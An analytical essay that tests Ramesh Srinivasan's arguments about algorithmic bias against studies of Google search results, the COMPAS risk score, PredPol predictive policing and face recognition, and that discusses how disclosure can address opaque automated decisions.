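# Ramesh Srinivasan on algorithmic bias, surveillance and opaque automated decisions

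## Who Srinivasan is and how he thinks technology becomes biased

Ramesh Srinivasan is a professor of information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who criticizes how large technology companies design and govern their products. His faculty page, UCLA's *Ramesh Srinivasan*, lists a degree in industrial engineering from Stanford (1998), a master's from the Media Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2002) and a doctorate in design from Harvard (2005), and he describes himself as a former developer of artificial intelligence. He has taught at UCLA since 2005, according to a biography from the digital-society conference re:publica. He founded the Digital Cultures Lab there, which studies how new technologies affect politics, work and culture around the world.

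He has written three books. *Whose Global Village?* (2017) is about designing technology with communities outside the Western mainstream, *After the Internet* (2017, with Adam Fish) is about technology and activism, and *Beyond the Valley* (2019) is about the power of the big platforms and some alternatives to them. In the 2020 presidential race he spoke publicly for Senator Bernie Sanders as a national surrogate. He writes as an advocate as well as a scholar, and he has made his case about bias largely in talks, essays and interviews for the general public, using examples rather than his own measurements.

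An *automated decision system* is software that makes, or strongly shapes, a decision about a person, such as a bank's program that turns down a loan application before any employee has read it. *Algorithmic bias* is a systematic tendency of such software to treat some groups worse than others without good reason. For example, a hiring program is biased if it ranks women below equally qualified men because the firm's past recruits were mostly men. A *black box* is a system whose owner hides its data, its rules or even its use from the people it affects, as when a rejected job applicant never learns that software sorted the applications.

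### The argument and the Cameroon search

In a talk for Big Think, a site that publishes short lectures, Srinivasan asked business leaders to examine their own values, to examine the data their products learn from, and to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The reasoning behind this advice has four steps:

1. People build their own outlook into the things they make.
2. Software learns from data that an unequal world has produced.
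3. Companies and institutions present such software as neutral or scientific.
4. The software therefore reproduces inequality while hiding it.

In the talk, Srinivasan states the first two premises outright. He says that people encode their ways of seeing into technology as they do into a poem, and that his own book is no exception. He touches on premise 3 only in a remark about the "myth" that AI is neutral. He drew the conclusion more fully in a January 2020 interview with Sophie Roell, *The best books on Silicon Valley*, where he said that society will end up engineering the worst forms of inequality because people treat technologies as neutral and often do not know that they are using one.

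In a 2017 essay for the news site Quartz, Srinivasan described searching Google for "Cameroon" before a trip there. The top results were Wikipedia and the CIA's World Factbook, both in English. No page from Cameroon appeared until the third page of results, and he noted that fewer than one user in ten reaches even the second. Engineers in North America and Europe had built a tool that looked universal but showed an African country from a Western perspective. He conceded that Cameroon naturally has fewer pages because it has fewer users and poorer access, but he asked whether Google shouldn't give more weight to a place's own information than to a foreign body's.

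Srinivasan's Cameroon search proves little on its own. As he says, the results depended on his location and language. They also depended on the spelling, since the French-speaking majority in Cameroon writes "Cameroun". But a much larger study, *Digital hegemonies* (Ballatore, Graham and Sen, 2017), found a similar pattern. It collected Google results for 188 capital cities on the engine's national versions and worked out where the content came from. In 61 countries the United States supplied more than half of the first page, and only eight African countries had a majority of local content.

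Its cause is harder to settle. Graham (2017), summing up *Digital Hegemonies*, gives two likely reasons: poorer countries produce much less for the web, and Google's ranking has always favored pages that many other pages link to. The strongest predictor of local results was a country's publishing industry, with scientific output used as a stand-in. Wealth and internet connections were not enough to ensure local results.

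The pattern has persisted as search has moved from lists of links to AI-written answers. In *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, Zha and Chang (2026) asked Google health questions from several countries and recorded the sources behind the AI-written summaries. For questions in English, 48.2% of the sources were local in Australia and 0.2% in Nigeria. They identified local sites by national web addresses, which would miss a Nigerian clinic with a .com address. In South Korea, the local share rose from 2.7% to 36.4% when they asked the same questions in Korean. Neither their study nor Srinivasan's single search in English can show whether local pages are scarce or the algorithm leaves them out.

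Language is only part of the explanation. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) simulated people searching from their own country in their own language, using 1,901 news events in nine countries. For these users, 41.3% of the news returned by conventional search engines was domestic. The share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower for four language models with web search. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the gaps may have changed. The domestic share was generally higher in countries with more registered websites, which again suggests that the supply of pages matters.

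### Designers, data and goals

Srinivasan's premises cover two sources of bias: what designers believe or fail to know, and data that reflects past unfairness. Bias can also come from the goal a system's owner sets, so fair-minded engineers with accurate data may still produce a bad result. The MacArthur Foundation's *Safiya Noble* gives an example from Noble's research on race and gender in search engines. In 2011, the first page of Google results for "Black girls" consisted mostly of pornographic and hypersexualized content. Noble argues that social values and economic incentives, above all advertising revenue, together shape such results.

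Srinivasan comes close to this point when he tells Roell that engineers learn to optimize for speed and efficiency, and that corporations must maximize profit or valuation. But he tends to treat the goal as part of the designers' values, and the Cameroon case shows why it is better to separate the two. If Google had staffed its search team entirely with Cameroonians but kept the same web and the same preference for heavily linked pages, the CIA's page would still have ranked near the top. A different ranking rule would have changed the list, and so would a web with more, and better linked, Cameroonian pages. The engineers' outlook matters here only through the rule they choose or leave unchanged. Srinivasan's own suggestion to give local sources extra weight would change the goal.

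*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports the field experiment that comes closest to a direct test of premise 1 against premise 2. About 400 programmers, most of them on a machine-learning course and the rest freelancers, each wrote a program to predict people's math scores from the details on a job application. The researchers randomly assigned the programmers to four groups. One group received training data that underrepresented some kinds of people, which is a realistic flaw, and another received data without the flaw. The other two received the flawed data and a reminder about bias, and one of these also got a plain-language guide to correcting it. The researchers then ran the programs on 20,000 new people whose real scores they knew, and compared predictions for applicants who were identical except for gender.

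Most of the bias came from the flawed data. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. Diversity did help when predictions were averaged. Two men's errors tended to coincide, so combining a man's predictions with a woman's gave better accuracy than combining two men's. The reminder also improved accuracy, mainly by making predictions less erratic rather than less biased. The guide reduced bias among programmers who understood it, but most did not follow it.

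This is evidence against the popular form of premise 1, that prejudiced or all-male teams write prejudiced code, though the finding on minorities is weak because only about 5% of the participants were Black or Latino. It doesn't rule out a broader form, because every programmer had the same assignment and nobody in the experiment chose what to predict, about whom, or whether to predict it at all. Srinivasan's more convincing examples are about such choices. He told Roell that Facebook treated the Burmese military as a legitimate source and the Rohingya, the victims of the military's genocide, as terrorists, and that local partners could have corrected this. On his account, the company's fault was ignorance more than prejudice, and changing a team's composition could plausibly remedy that.

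In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) asked ChatGPT to make 20.3 million forced comparisons, such as which of two countries has smarter people. They attribute the skew in its answers to both the training data and developers who are mostly male, white and Western. But an audit of answers alone cannot show how much each cause contributed.

Even a thoroughly diverse team would produce a biased program if it trained the program on skewed arrest records. For example, imagine that 10 in every 100 residents use illegal drugs in each of two districts, but police patrol one so heavily that they arrest four users per 100 residents there and only one per 100 in the other. A program that learns to predict arrests from these records will rate residents of the first district as four times the risk. Its arrest predictions will be accurate, but they will be a poor guide to drug use, which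 is equally common in both districts. The team can reject the records, look for a better measure such as a survey, or turn the job down, and a member who grew up under the heavy patrols may be the first to see the need. Premise 2 therefore explains why such systems go wrong. Premise 1 matters mostly for whether anyone notices and has the standing to act, and the experiment's reminders suggest that people who notice a fault also need the technique to correct it.

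Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* describes an early example of the data problem. The medical school at St George's Hospital in London automated its admissions and found the results sexist and xenophobic, because the school's own past decisions had been too. The school was surprised because it had expected a computer not to discriminate.

That surprise is some support for premise 3, but Srinivasan offers little more. In *The Future of Silicon Valley*, an excerpt from *Beyond the Valley*, he says the "statistical" or "mathematical" air of the COMPAS risk score and the PredPol policing program makes prejudice hard to see, but he cites no survey of what judges or police officers believe about them. In his Big Think talk, he says that Americans of every demographic want something done about big technology, which they would be less likely to want if they were in awe of machines they thought neutral.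 Numbers can also impress people on either side of the dispute. *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020) quotes Kamala Harris, then a senator, on AI that hides bias behind a "scientific veneer of objectivity", and adds that critics of AI use mathematics and credentials too. Premise 3 is probably true of some offices and courtrooms, but Srinivasan has not shown that it is true of people in general.

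Premise 4 says that software both reproduces and hides inequality. The first claim follows from premise 2, at least where nobody corrects the data. The second depends on who has access to the software. Cowgill and colleagues could change an applicant's gender, hold everything else fixed and see what difference it made, and they point out that researchers can rarely examine human decisions in this way. Discrimination can therefore be easier to find in software that outsiders can test than in a human manager's decisions. Software does hide inequality, as Srinivasan fears, when its owner refuses all inspection, so secrecy matters more than automation for this part of his case.

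### Which biases are unjust?

Srinivasan uses the word "bias" in two senses, and the step from one to the other is the weak point of his argument. In the Big Think talk, a bias is an outlook that every human being has and that doesn't make a person bad or wrong. When he discusses policing and credit, a bias is an injustice to Black people, women or the poor. But if every technology has an outlook, having one can't distinguish unjust technologies from the rest. A spam filter favors some senders over others, and a lender favors applicants with steady incomes. The definition of algorithmic bias includes the words "without good reason", but none of the four premises defines a good reason.

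His texts do contain the elements of a reply. Speaking to Roell about credit scores that mark poor people as less creditworthy, he says he understands the logic, then asks what kind of world people should be living in. Without disputing the prediction, he objects to letting it decide who gets a loan when past inequality helped to make it true. In the book excerpt, Srinivasan names values he would safeguard, including social context, civic decision-making and empathy. He also insists that the people a system affects must have power over its design. Together, these views amount to a test: a bias is unjust when it adds to the burdens of people who already carry more than their share and who had no say in it.

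That criterion distinguishes the arrest program from the spam filter, but it is less useful when values conflict. Lending more to people who are more likely to default may leave some of them deeper in debt, and members of the same community may disagree about whether they want more police or fewer. Srinivasan's answer is to let those affected decide, but that raises the question of who speaks for them.

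### His allies, and what he adds

Other critics of his generation share much of this view. In the introduction to *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), Noble also argues premise 1, that people with values devise the formulas behind automated decisions. In *Race After Technology* (2019), the sociologist Ruha Benjamin argues that automation can deepen discrimination while appearing neutral, even if no racist programmer intends it. She calls this the "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow segregation laws. *Ruha Benjamin*, in the E3W Review of Books, explains that the term includes even designs that try to fix racial bias and end up doing the opposite. Her account fits the experimental evidence better than premise 1 does, because it doesn't require the programmer to be prejudiced. For *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks followed automated welfare, housing and child-protection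 decisions in three places in the United States. Srinivasan shares her concern with poverty and with how public agencies treat people who have no choice but to deal with them.

All three write mainly about the United States. Srinivasan's fieldwork in Latin America, Asia and Africa leads him to focus on harm to a different group, the billions of users whom designers never had in mind. It also gives him examples of working alternatives, such as the mobile phone network that indigenous communities in Oaxaca, Mexico, own and run through local assemblies. But it complicates his call to open everything up. He wrote in Quartz that some of the communities he has worked with, including the Zuni, deliberately guard certain knowledge and regard the Western ideal of free information as contrary to their traditions.

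## Risk scores and predictive policing: his main examples tested

In the published excerpt from *Beyond the Valley*, Srinivasan argues mainly from two American systems. COMPAS, sold by the company Northpointe (now equivant), gives courts and probation officers a *risk score*, a number estimating how likely a person is to commit another crime. PredPol is a *predictive policing* program that uses past crime data to forecast where crime will happen and marks those places for patrol. Srinivasan holds that both systems do the most harm to minorities and the poor, and that both depend on secret data.

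### The COMPAS cases

Srinivasan takes his cases from ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old in Florida, picked up a child's bicycle and scooter worth $80 with a friend. COMPAS rated Borden a higher risk than Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man who had shoplifted $86.35 worth of goods and had served years in prison for armed robbery. Paul Zilly went to prison in Wisconsin for stealing a lawn mower and some tools, after the judge saw his high score for violent reoffending.

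*Machine Bias*, the original report by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), strengthens the comparison by adding that two years later Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving eight years for a warehouse burglary. But Srinivasan calls Borden a girl "without a criminal record" and then mentions a juvenile misdemeanor. She did have a record of juvenile misdemeanors.

He also writes that COMPAS "doomed" Zilly to a harsher sentence than he might otherwise have received. The judge did throw out a plea deal for a year in county jail and impose two years in state prison. On appeal, Northpointe's founder Tim Brennan testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing. The judge then cut the term by six months, to the 18 months he said he would probably have given without COMPAS.

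Srinivasan infers from the cases of Borden and Prater that race, age and gender count for more in the score than a felony conviction. Angwin and colleagues found no question about race among the 137 on the COMPAS form, so race is not an input. Age is a better explanation for the two scores. ProPublica's analysis found that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for race, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending.

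Srinivasan says the rating is based on questions about fights at school and a parent's imprisonment. The company, equivant, disputes this in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. It says that most of the 137 items assess a person's needs and that the risk score uses only six inputs, which it does not list there.

Leaving race out of a formula does not remove race's influence. Brennan, the product's creator, told ProPublica that it is hard to build a score without items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that the score is less accurate without them. His admission supports Srinivasan's argument better than Srinivasan's own inference from two defendants.

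### How both sides could be right about COMPAS

ProPublica's larger claim rests mainly on a comparison of 7,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters got their COMPAS scores through the state's open-records law, kept only those from before trial, and matched names and birth dates to criminal records. They counted any new arrest within two years as reoffending, except for traffic tickets and some minor violations. They treated a medium or high score as a sign that someone was at risk of reoffending.

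They then calculated the *false positive rate*, which is the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the software had wrongly flagged, as a percentage of all who did not reoffend. It was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. COMPAS made the opposite error more often for white defendants, giving low scores to 48% of those who reoffended, compared with 28% of Black defendants who reoffended.

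Srinivasan turns this into a different claim, that COMPAS flagged Black defendants as "twice as likely to commit crimes" as white ones. The two-to-one ratio applies only to people with no new arrest. ProPublica's counts show that COMPAS flagged 59% of all Black defendants and 35% of all white defendants. Neither pair of figures means that the software rated a typical Black defendant as twice the risk.

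He also reports that the predictions about violent crime were wrong 80% of the time. That figure covers only the people COMPAS flagged for violence, 20% of whom were arrested for a new violent crime. Across everyone it scored, COMPAS was right about 70% of the time. That doesn't vindicate it, because violent rearrests were so rare that rating everybody low would have been right 89% of the time.

Northpointe replied with a different measure, *predictive value*, which is the share of flagged people who went on to reoffend. By this measure, COMPAS treated Black and white defendants about equally. In ProPublica's own data, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended.

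Both findings can be true at once. In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and 500 people in A and 300 in B will reoffend. The software flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
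| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Predictive value | 300 of 500 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

Group A has more reoffenders, so the software flags more people there and makes more mistakes. Group A also has fewer people who would not have reoffended, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that this conflict is general. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the predictive value and *c* the share of reoffenders whom the software catches. Then:

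false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

If a risk score has the same predictive value in two groups and catches the same share of reoffenders in each, but the groups reoffend at different rates, their false positive rates must differ too. We could lower group A's false positive rate to 17% and keep its predictive value at 60%, but we would then catch only 26% of its reoffenders instead of 60%.

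Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores expressed as probabilities. They considered three conditions: a score means the same thing in both groups, people who reoffend get the same average score in both, and people who don't reoffend do too. No method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Even meeting them approximately requires something close to one of those two cases.

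These proofs weaken the charge of bias in one respect. In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. If COMPAS had the same predictive value for both groups and caught the same share of reoffenders in each, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, partly because COMPAS caught a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. Most of the gap could therefore appear even if the score's designers had no prejudice, so the gap is not evidence that they did.

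But the proofs do not make COMPAS fair. Somebody still has to choose which kind of equality to give up, and that choice can affect sentencing. Chouldechova applied a hypothetical sentencing rule, based on Pennsylvania's guidelines, to the Broward data. For all but the most serious charges, Black defendants would have received longer average sentences than white defendants, both among those who reoffended and among those who did not. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to let predictive values differ a little, for example by setting a different cutoff for each group, to bring the error rates closer together.

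The data may also be wrong in a way that no formula corrects, because they record new arrests rather than new crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch Black offenders more often than white ones, the gap between 51% and 39% exaggerates the real difference, and the equal predictive values on which Northpointe relied are partly a result of policing.

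Srinivasan's claim that race outweighs a felony conviction in the score therefore fails. His broader objection still holds: when courts attach penalties to the score, more of its mistakes fall on people from a group that may already face heavier policing.

### PredPol and the feedback loop

For PredPol, Srinivasan relies on *This Is a Story About Nerds and Cops*, an essay by the writer Jackie Wang (2017). Wang describes how officers received maps with red boxes, each 500 feet square, and patrolled those areas to catch or deter criminals. The developers adapted equations for earthquake aftershocks, assuming that one crime makes others nearby more likely for a while. The inputs were the type, place and time of past crimes, with no information about individuals. Wang objects that place can stand in for race because American neighborhoods differ so much in racial makeup.

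Srinivasan asks whether a prediction might reflect only earlier patrols of the same area. Officers record offenses on patrol, and those records are then used to decide where they patrol next. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but last month officers recorded 55 offenses in one and 45 in the other. The software sends extra patrols to the first district, where officers now notice 20% more offenses and record 66. The gap in recorded offenses has grown from 10 to 21, although residents of both districts behave as before.

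Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this idea on drug crime in Oakland, California. They combined a national survey of drug use with a simulated population that matched the city's, and estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland. Yet police had made about 200 times more drug arrests in two clusters of mostly poor, non-white neighborhoods than elsewhere. Lum and Isaac also ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011, and found that it would have sent patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

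They then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and fed those extra crimes back into the algorithm. It assigned a steadily higher probability to crime being concentrated in the places it had already chosen.

The simulation shows that the loop is possible, but not how strong it was in any real city. The 20% figure was an assumption, and PredPol did not forecast drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that she and Isaac chose drugs because surveys offer an independent check on police records. She added that the loop would arise even if the first records were representative, and that any reasonable model would have produced similar predictions from the same data.

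How far the result applies to other crimes depends on how police learn about them. Police mostly discover drug possession by looking for it, whereas a car owner usually reports a stolen car whether or not a patrol is near. The feedback loop should therefore be weaker for car theft, but it won't vanish because people in some neighborhoods are less willing to call the police.

### What the field trials found

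Srinivasan writes that little evidence links PredPol to any fall in crime, because crime had been falling across the country since the 1990s. This is a good objection when a police department credits the software because burglaries fell after it arrived, but it doesn't apply to a randomized experiment like the one PredPol's developers had published four years before his book.

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared patrols guided by an algorithm with patrols guided by police crime analysts' forecasts. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews such programs, reports that in three Los Angeles divisions the algorithm's patrols led to an average of 7.4% less crime (burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles) per 1,000 minutes of patrol. Because the control group was also patrolled, the result concerns the algorithm's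 advantage over an analyst, not the total effect of patrolling.

The trial's main weakness is its lack of independence. Architecture of Surveillance's *Predpol*, a page by critics of the program, lists five of the seven authors as PredPol developers. Wang complained in 2017 that no disinterested outsider had confirmed the company's claims, and this trial does not provide that confirmation.

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Mohler and a colleague used arrest data from the same Los Angeles experiments, again comparing the software with human analysts. They found no significant differences in the proportion of arrests by racial or ethnic group, which counts against the fear that the software made arrests more unequal than they already were. But the analysts work from much the same police records as the software. If both sent too many officers to Black and Latino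 neighborhoods, this comparison would not reveal it.

Reporters later examined the predictions themselves, after finding millions of them through a link on the Los Angeles Police Department's website, according to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021). The Markup's *Investigations and Tools* (2021) reports that they analyzed more than 5.9 million predictions for dozens of police agencies and found persistent differences in race and income between the neighborhoods PredPol targeted and those it did not.

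This evidence is much broader than the Oakland simulation, and it concerns predictions that police really received. It still isn't enough to tell whether a forecast was biased or accurately reflected more crime in that place. The reporters also couldn't trace what officers did with the predictions, because only one of the 38 agencies supplied more than a few days of data on when officers were in the marked zones, and those data were sparse.

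### The gang paper and the gang database

Srinivasan wrongly describes how PredPol works. He writes that it uses the number of suspects, the main weapon and the location to produce a "partially generative neural network", which he explains as an algorithmically written crime report. He says police then use these details to map gang territory.

He is describing a separate project, which Seo, Chan and colleagues reported in *Partially Generative Neural Networks for Gang Crime Classification with Partial Information* (2018). Their program classifies past violent crimes as gang-related or not, while PredPol forecasts where new crimes will occur. Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist at UCLA, worked on both, which probably explains the mix-up.

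The details differ too. When an officer's written account of a crime is missing, the network generates a numerical substitute for it, not a written report, and uses that to classify the crime. A map of gang territory from 2009 was one of the program's inputs, not its output. Srinivasan also says that PredPol's selling point was avoiding "messy" crime descriptions, but Seo and colleagues found those descriptions especially useful. On a standard accuracy measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their program scored 0.92 on the 2016 crimes with the written account and 0.85 without it.

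The same confusion affects his point about California's gang database. He calls it "the very source" of the information behind the algorithms and notes that it listed 42 supposed gang members aged one or younger. None of PredPol's three inputs is a list of gang members. Seo and colleagues used Los Angeles crime records in which gang-division officers had marked the gang-related cases, and they do not mention the state database.

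Those officers may have consulted the database when they judged whether a suspect belonged to a gang, so its errors could have reached the classifier indirectly. That is a reason to worry about the research project, but it has no bearing on PredPol.

### Why Los Angeles stopped

The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in April 2020. Their chief, Michel Moore, attributed the decision to budget strain from the pandemic. Activists had campaigned against the department's data programs for years, and Bhuiyan (2021), in *LAPD Ended Predictive Policing Programs amid Public Outcry*, adds that a newer effort shares many of those programs' flaws. The decision is therefore weak evidence about whether PredPol's forecasts were accurate or fair.

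Some of the criticism concerned software other than PredPol. The Appeal's *LAPD retreats from predictive policing for now* describes a part of the department's system that scored individuals by risk, which PredPol never did.

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, and the policing-technology company SoundThinking later absorbed it, but the forecasting method remained in use. Das, Banerjee and Sun (2025) write that many police departments use software to forecast crime hotspots, and that unreported crimes can distort the forecasts and lead to too much or too little policing, especially in vulnerable communities. They propose a statistical method that accounts for the missing reports. Lum and Isaac raised the same problem nine years earlier, and Das, Banerjee and Sun treat it as unresolved. A better estimate of crime still would not settle how many officers a neighborhood should have.

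### "Is this not better than a racist judge?"

Defenders of risk scores often ask this question. Srinivasan replies that it allows only two options, racist judges or racist algorithms. He would rather demand technologies that put racial justice first and are designed with the people the system most often criminalizes.

Srinivasan is right that there are more than two options. A court can use scores to assign treatment and keep them out of sentencing, which is roughly what Mark Boessenecker, a California judge, does. Srinivasan quotes Boessenecker's remark that a child molester with a job might score low while a homeless drunk scores high, but leaves out the judge's conclusion. Angwin and colleagues report that Boessenecker finds the scores helpful for choosing probation conditions and warns other judges that the scores don't show who belongs in prison.

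A court could also use a simpler score that anybody can check. A 2018 article found that a two-question scale predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. In its response, equivant objected that the researchers had probably built and tested the scale on the same data, which makes a method look better than it is. Even so, the result suggests that courts may gain little accuracy from a secret formula.

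But a defendant will face a judge with or without a score, and it matters which is worse. Chouldechova points to a large literature in which statistical tools tend to predict more accurately than professionals. That only partly favors the scores, because a more accurate prediction can still lead to an unfair sentence, and judges decide for themselves how to use it.

The judges in ProPublica's reporting used the scores very differently. Zilly's judge overturned a plea deal because of one. John Hurley, who handled most pretrial hearings in Broward County, said he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. He had raised Borden's bond from the recommended $0 to $1,000, and could not recall whether her score had influenced him. If it did not, her two nights in jail resulted from the judge's own decision, and the most famous example used against COMPAS is partly evidence against human judgment.

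It is hard to tell from broader figures how risk scores affect time in jail or prison. Virginia's judges, using a different risk tool, sent nearly half of the nonviolent offenders they assessed in 2014 to alternatives to prison. The state's prison population had grown 5% since 2005, compared with 31% in the previous decade, but other changes in crime or sentencing could account for the slowdown. In Broward County, people with higher scores spent slightly longer in jail before trial, but Angwin and colleagues caution that they may also have been poorer and less able to pay bond.

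Researchers would have to randomly give scores to some judges and not others to answer the defenders' question, then compare both the racial gaps in the judges' decisions and the later arrests. Srinivasan's reply does not remove the need for this test, since any technology he prefers would have to pass it too. That technology would also face the same conflict between kinds of fairness, which Kleinberg and colleagues show applies to human decision-makers as much as to software. Involving the people most affected could not remove that conflict, but it would give them a say in which mistakes a court should risk.

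## Hidden systems: surveillance, face recognition, credit and hiring

People can't challenge a system's mistakes if they don't know the system exists. In his Big Think talk, Srinivasan complained that people deal with AI systems all the time without anyone telling them. They don't know what data a system holds about them, what values guide its decisions, or how those decisions might affect their lives.

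His argument about opacity implies that people lose some control with each kind of ignorance. Someone who doesn't know that software was used to judge them has no reason to question the result. If they know but can't see the data, they can't find a mistake in it, and finding one is little use if nobody has to listen. The argument does not depend on bias, since even a fair and accurate program could wrong people who had no way to challenge its decisions.

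### What disclosure can cure

Srinivasan says that all of this "should be opened up", but disclosure helps more with some kinds of opacity than others. A system can be opaque because nobody admits to using it, because its owner keeps its workings secret, or because the model is too complex for anyone to explain.

Undisclosed use is the easiest problem to fix, because it takes only a notice that people see. FRONTLINE, the American documentary series, reports that hiring managers, courts, police and hospitals sometimes use AI without the knowledge of the people they screen. At US airports, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) scans travelers' faces, and citizens may refuse. In *Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, Joy Buolamwini (2024) reports on travelers who responded to the Algorithmic Justice League, the campaign group she founded.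 More than 90% said they had received no clear information about the scans, and more than 95% said officers had not asked for their participation. These travelers volunteered their answers to a campaign about the right to opt out, so the shares among all travelers may be lower. Buolamwini also photographed a sign with light-blue letters on dark blue, partly hidden behind a barrier.

A better sign would give travelers some power, because they can decline the scan and still fly. Telling job applicants that software will read their applications gives them little power if their only alternative is not to apply.

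When a system is a trade secret, its owner could explain it but won't. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that leading vendors reveal little about their methods or training images, and that they choose whether to enter the government's accuracy tests. A law could force vendors to disclose more, and a police department could do the same by making disclosure a condition of purchase. Outsiders can also test a system without seeing its code.

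Disclosure helps least when a system is opaque because it is complex. A typical face recognition network contains tens of millions of numbers, which training adjusts little by little. Even if its owner published them all, a suspect would not learn why the software mistook a stranger's face for theirs. Institutions can measure how often such a model is wrong, or use a simpler one where people are entitled to an explanation. Srinivasan's call for openness is therefore a strong response to undisclosed use and trade secrecy, but it is not enough where the model itself is hard to understand.

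### From social media feeds to police software

Srinivasan and Rene Bermudez published *How Silicon Valley is putting our rights at risk*, a CNN opinion piece, during the protests over policing in the summer of 2020. They wrote that the algorithms behind social media feeds are "just like" the programs that technology companies sell to police departments, because both are hidden. In each case, a private company considers its own profits when making choices that affect the public, and nobody outside the company can check those choices.

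The comparison is fair as far as secrecy goes, but a city council can refuse to buy a program that the vendor won't explain, whereas no public body buys Facebook's feed. The possible harm is also different. A bad feed may mislead millions of people slightly, and any of them can close the app, while a bad match in a police search may put one person in jail. The case for letting that person inspect the evidence is much stronger than the case for publishing a ranking formula, which spammers would also read.

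In October, during the 2026 California elections, Srinivasan spoke to the Los Angeles Times about influencers whom campaigns had paid to take sides over a proposed tax on billionaires. He warned that personalized feeds, AI and targeted messages can show voters such different information that they struggle to reach a shared understanding of the issues, according to UCLA's *California’s billionaire tax battle heats up as paid influencers target voters*. In November he told Amos (2026), in *Artificial intelligence flourished in California election advertising*, that "AI slop", meaning low-quality generated content, was less of a problem than the use of AI to create and promote political messages. He also called for more oversight of how platforms and AI companies collect personal data and use it to target voters, according to UCLA's *How AI is reshaping California election advertising*.

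These are brief comments to reporters. Amos cites researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project, who found that campaigns across the country had spent more than $137 million on AI-generated ads by mid-October, with Republican groups behind about 80% of the messages. Those figures include AI-generated ads whether or not anyone aimed them at particular voters. Many of the ads were obvious fakes, such as one of a candidate for governor fighting as a gladiator. Viewers could learn from a label that a realistic image is false, but not why they received the ad or what their neighbors saw instead. Srinivasan's concern about this hidden targeting is reasonable, though he offers no evidence of how many votes it changes.

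### Face recognition and its errors

Face recognition software turns each photo into a set of numbers and calculates how similar two sets are. If the similarity is above a cutoff, the system reports a match. *One-to-one matching* compares a face with a single stored picture, as when a border officer checks a traveler against a passport. *One-to-many matching* compares a face with many stored pictures, as when police search mugshots for an unknown suspect.

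Searching a gallery is riskier because every stored face is another chance of a false match. At a cutoff that wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, a search of 1.6 million mugshots would produce 1.6 false matches on average. Police can raise the cutoff, but then they will miss more of the people they are looking for.

The best-known evidence of bias comes from a different task, classifying faces by gender. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru collected 1,270 photos of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and tested how well three companies' programs could tell the men from the women. One program was right 93.7% of the time overall, but, as Buolamwini recalls in her testimony, it was 20.8 percentage points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The worst of the three misclassified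 34.7% of the darker-skinned women. The study showed that a good average can hide a bad result for one group. It did not test whether software can tell one person from another, and the programs are now long out of date.

The main evidence on face recognition itself comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. It runs vendors' software on more than a billion pairs of photos of different people and counts the false matches, using country of origin as a stand-in for race. The Federation of American Scientists reports the results for the leading systems as of March 2025. The top system wrongly matched West African women over 65 about once in 50 comparisons, and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000. Across the ten best systems, the average false match rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for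 Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as high for women as for men. The rate at which systems failed to match two photos of the same person varied much less between groups.

The size of these ratios is uncertain because some groups are small, cameras differ between countries, and a photo filed under the wrong name can look like a false match. The chief scientist of one leading vendor estimates that the racial difference in practice is a factor of about 1.5. But NIST's photos are passport quality, and the federation cites some evidence that the differences grow as image quality falls. Researchers agree on the direction of the bias, but nobody has measured it well on the blurry surveillance footage that matters most in criminal cases.

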